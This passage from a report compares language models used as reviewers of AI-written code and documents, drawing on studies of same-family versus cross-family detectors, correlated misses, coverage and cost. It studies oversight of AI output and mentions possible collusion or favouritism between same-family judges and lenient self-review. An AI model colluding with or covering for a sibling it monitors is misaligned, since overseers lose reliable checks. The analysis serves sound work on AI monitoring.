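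People would then have to examine the transcripts the two judges disagreed on. A transcript that only the Claude judge passed could reflect a blind spot, favouritism, collusion or a false alarm by the other model. Agreement on nearly everything would be good evidence against favouritism and collusion within the Claude family, but weaker evidence that the judges had caught all the misbehaviour, because unrelated models also miss many of the same things.

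## When is a detector from another family the better choice?

A developer who can run only one detector should usually pick the one that misses least, whatever its family. The choice is harder when one detector is already in place, because the second is useful only for catching what the first misses.

### Choosing a second reviewer

Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of every 100 flawed programs. The developer could add a sibling that also misses 20%, with misses that correlate at 0.5 with the first reviewer's. Or the developer could add an outsider that misses more, but whose misses correlate at only 0.1. The joint-miss formula shows how many flaws would get past both reviewers:

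| Second reviewer | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Outsider | 35% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Weaker outsider | 50% | 0.1 | 12% |

In the middle row, independent errors would give 0.20 × 0.35, or 7%, and the correlation adds another 1.9 points.

On its own, the outsider is the worse reviewer, missing 35 flaws while the sibling misses 20. But of the 20 flaws the first reviewer missed, the outsider catches about 11 and the sibling catches 8. The first reviewer had already caught most of what the sibling catches. The outsider loses this advantage when its own miss rate reaches 50%.

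A correlation of 0.1 is optimistic, though. Kohli's judges correlated at 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. With those figures, the outsider is the better choice only if its miss rate is below about 23%, compared with the sibling's 20%. Even with the widest gap among the studies compared earlier (0.67 and 0.53), that threshold rises only to about 27%. So an outsider normally has to be almost as good a detector as the sibling to be worth choosing. A developer can compare the candidates directly by collecting flaws that the current reviewer missed and counting how many each one catches.

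A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless programs and the developer blocks anything that either one flags, the first reviewer and the sibling, again with a correlation of 0.5, together block 14.5% of harmless programs. The first reviewer and the outsider block 18.1%, because with a low correlation their false alarms, like their misses, overlap less often. *The End of Code Review* recommends this kind of rule, in which several agents, possibly built on different models, must all approve a change.

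### An experiment with 900 reviews

Song's October 2026 experiment tested pairs of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece. Each of the ten review arrangements covered all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 review sessions.

The two shares that F1 combines are precision, $P$ (how many of the reported problems match a planted error), and recall, $R$ (one minus the miss rate):

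$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$

A review that reports eight problems, including two of the five planted errors, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 31%. A reported flaw that nobody planted counts as a false alarm, even if it is real.

| Reviewer | Sees the original request? | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
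| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | No | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | Yes | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | Yes | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
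| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation, second pass | Yes | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance, because after a correction for multiple tests, only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from a fresh-session review (the fourth row). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from another family, scored no better than Opus did when reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

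The better detector depended on the kind of work, a difference the averages don't show. On the tutorials, all six outside arrangements scored between 30% and 42%, while all four Opus arrangements scored between 17% and 25%. On code, Opus in a new conversation scored 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt. Gaps in knowledge particular to the outside detectors caused about 9% of their false alarms, mostly when they claimed that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist.

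To see whether two reviews found the same errors, Song used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of errors that both found divided by the number that at least one found. In the first run, a fresh-session Opus review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common and found 85 between them, so the overlap was 35/85, or 41%. Averaged over all runs, overlap was 52% between two fresh Opus sessions, 46% between Opus and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Opus and Gemini Flash. (A low overlap isn't always useful. If one reviewer finds 40 errors and another finds 10 of the same 40, their overlap is only 25%, but the second adds nothing.)

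Those 85 errors are 56.7% of the 150. Two fresh-session Opus reviews together found only 64, or 42.7%. The difference was statistically significant and is the best evidence in the experiment for choosing a second reviewer from another model family.

But GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own, 64 compared with at most 37 for the second Opus review in the pair. The joint-miss formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It puts the correlation at 0.31 for Opus and GPT-5.4, and at 0.36 or 0.49 for the two Opus reviews, depending on which later run was the partner. If the second Opus review had found 64 errors with the same correlation to the first, the two would have covered 52% to 56%. So about 10 to 13 of the 14 points came from GPT-5.4 finding more errors, and only 1 to 4 from it finding different ones. Song's own comparison fits this estimate, since the mixed pair covered only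 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that was not significant.

A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Song also repeated the comparison on public data from an older benchmark of errors in model responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus changed recall on that benchmark by 0.5 points, which was not a detectable difference.

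The experiment has serious limits. It has a single author, and one model wrote all the work. That model also planted the errors, so the test doesn't show whether Opus overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. Song can't check the records of the Opus reviews against raw output because another session transcribed them. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but many of the fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. Above all, each outside model differed from Opus in ability as well as family, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

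### Does a new conversation help?

The same Opus reviews appear in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which defines fresh-session review as giving the reviewer only the finished work and a standard prompt.

In the first version of that paper, Song reported that a fresh session beat every kind of self-review, but he withdrew part of that claim in the second version. For one run of the same-conversation reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's real output. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over a single self-review shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The fresh session still clearly beat a second pass in the same conversation.

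The F1 of the fresh-session reviews also varied a lot between runs with the same model and prompt: 37.2% in the first, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. That spread is wider than the gap between any two reviewers in the table, so a company that compares two reviewers on a single run could easily choose the wrong one.

The small gap between 27.1% and 28.6% seems to conflict with the strong leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches in the same session. One possible reason is that Song's study used errors planted in separate sessions, whereas that leniency was strongest for work the model had written itself. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, so it makes sense as a default even if its benefit is uncertain.

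### Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, as reviewers of their own and each other's code. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems, then reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests decided which programs were correct.

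| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Fixed | Broken | Cost per problem | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

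GPT-5.5 wrote 33 incorrect programs. Claude fixed 26 of them and GPT-5.5 fixed 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude wrote ten incorrect programs, and each reviewer fixed three, so a reviewer from a different family had no advantage in repairing Claude's mistakes. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 correct programs, in one case by replacing a working solution with a new design that failed.

These results broadly agree with Song's. In both studies, a strong reviewer from another family did somewhat better than same-model review, while a weaker one had no advantage or did harm. The studies seem to differ on how well GPT reviews Claude's work, since GPT-5.4 had the highest score in Song's experiment. But when only code is counted, Claude reviewed its own work better than GPT did in both studies.

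Xiang and colleagues measured repair, which isn't quite the same as detection. Their reviewer could recognize a flaw but fail to fix it, and it couldn't approve a program without resubmitting it. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading GPT-5.5's answer.

For these problems, changing the writer from GPT-5.5 to Claude was also a better use of money than adding a reviewer. Claude working alone got more problems right than any reviewed version of GPT-5.5, at about half the cost of having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs. Claude's review cost about $1.40 for each additional correct program, compared with $0.95 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. Replacing self-review with Claude's review gained only six more correct programs, at about $2.50 each.

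In GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, a GPT model can review the work of a Claude agent. On a benchmark of difficult software tasks, adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Opus 4.6. The reviewer may have helped because it only lists concerns and leaves the agent to decide what to change. GitHub (2026) later added the option for Claude to review GPT's work. GitHub's published results don't include a same-family reviewer for comparison, so a second Claude might have closed much of the gap too.

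### A larger grid of writers and reviewers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared many more pairings, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge. In each pairing, one model answered and another accepted or rejected the answer. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

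For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, 22 points more than the model's original 60%.

The average gain was largest when the reviewer came from another family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This was especially clear for models trained to reason. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models have little to gain from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, while the older Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

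Some of the family effect could come from differences in ability. A reviewer from a strong family mostly reviews strong relatives. If they are right 90% of the time, review can raise their accuracy by at most 10 points, compared with 60 points for a weak model from another family that is right 40% of the time. Strong relatives' remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would raise the reviewer's miss rate even without bias.

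The study's family labels are also imperfect. It counts the DeepSeek models as a separate family, but they must be the distilled versions built on Qwen and Llama, because none of the models had more than 72 billion parameters. This labeling may have made the benefit of using a detector from another family look smaller than it is.

### Cheaper changes

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how much a reviewer's results can change without a new model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. The usual reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each function eight times, and a function counted as flagged if the reviewer found a problem serious enough to block it in any reading.

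Terra, which is from another family, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sibling of the writer, have different thresholds for what is worth blocking, so which one looks better depends on how problems are counted. Terra flagged 33 of the 110 flawed functions and Sonnet only four, but Terra also flagged far more of the sound functions (16.0%, compared with 3.3%). When Dong counted every problem a reviewer mentioned, including minor ones, Sonnet flagged more of the flawed functions (59.1%, compared with 34.5%) but also more of the sound ones (34.0%, compared with 19.3%).

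The settings differed too. Sonnet ran with randomness turned off and gave nearly the same answer every time, so its repeated readings added little. With a single reading, Terra's lead shrank from 26.4 points to 10.1.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the reviewer to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover, raised recall by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7. This effect was about as large as that of switching from Sonnet to Terra. The table lists it with the other changes, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because the studies used different material and measures.

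| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start a new conversation and withhold the request | F1 from 27.1% to 28.6% (not significant) |
| Withhold the request from an outside reviewer | F1 changes by −0.2 to +3.0 points (not tested) |
| Add one sentence to the prompt | Recall +30.9 points, false alarms +20.7 points |
| Replace the only reviewer with an outsider, same prompt | F1 from 28.6% to between 27.0% and 32.1% (not significant) |
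| Make the second of two reviewers an outsider | Coverage from 42.7% to 56.7% |

A reviewer that doesn't see the original request must judge only the work itself. In Song's experiment, the two Gemini models scored slightly higher without the request, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Gemini Flash's gain shrinks if its failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. A reviewer without the request also can't notice when a program works well but doesn't do what was asked.

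Different prompts can also make one model look for different things. Song had three models audit two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a system designer. Findings overlapped by 23% when the viewpoint changed and by 15% when the model changed. Changing the model therefore produced modestly more variety than changing the viewpoint, but nobody checked which findings were real.

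Running the same reviewer again is another cheap option, with mixed results. Terra's recall on Dong's flawed functions rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight. But in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, 85% of the known vulnerabilities that a model found at least once in five runs turned up in every run. The reports that matched no known vulnerability varied much more, and half appeared only once. Some of these may be real flaws, but a developer would have to check them all to find out.

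### What mixed reviewers cost

Pooling reviews from several models requires extra model calls and also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to deal with. When Dong pooled 20 readings from Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5, recall rose to 48.2%, but the share of sound functions flagged also rose, to 36.0%.

About 11% of the functions that passed the visible tests were flawed. Out of 1,000 such functions, Terra's eight readings would therefore catch about 32 flawed ones and block 143 sound ones. The pool would catch about 52 and block 321. It finds 20 more flaws at the price of 178 more false alarms, which might be worthwhile for a program that controls a medical device but probably not for an office script. (Some of the "false" alarms may be justified, since passing the hidden tests doesn't prove that a function is correct.)

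### When another family adds little

A detector from another family can't add much if the first detector already finds nearly everything. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, planted five inconsistencies in a short set of instructions for AI agents and had models from four companies look for them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five in each of three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one in a single run, so running it a second time would have been enough to find them all. Grok 4.3 missed a different one every time. Calboreanu takes these results as evidence against a blind spot specific to Claude, which had written and audited the real instructions that the test imitated. But five defects that most models find are too few and too easy to show much about blind spots.

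Every family may miss the same flaws. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models from four companies on 150 code changes. None of the five found anything in 19 of the changes. Four of the models caught none of the performance problems, such as database queries that could return unlimited results, and the fifth caught 4.5%. All five caught about 70% of the security flaws.

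Kumar and colleagues attribute the missed performance problems to the changes, which didn't show how much data the program would handle. Missing information was also a problem in Dong's study. The three models in the pool never flagged 57 of the 110 flawed functions, and two other model-based ratings agreed that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. When the necessary information is missing, a reviewer from any family has to guess, so supplying a fuller specification or running more tests will help more than adding another model.

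The second check doesn't have to be a language model. In another of Dong's studies, Terra and a simple rule-based program looked for faults planted in 140 small tables of scientific data. Terra missed 54% of the faults and the program missed 34%, but only 20% of the faults escaped both. By the joint-miss formula, their misses correlated at about 0.07, below the invented outsider's 0.1 and far below the correlations typical of unrelated language models. The program raised no false alarms on the clean tables.

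This figure depends on the mix of faults, which Dong chose. For example, the program was good at finding duplicated rows, while Terra was good at detecting columns in the wrong units. Rules also miss faults that nobody wrote a rule for. In Dong's test on research reports, an automatic check that every number matched its source caught all 49 reports with mismatched figures. It caught none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared everywhere, while Terra caught 23 of them.
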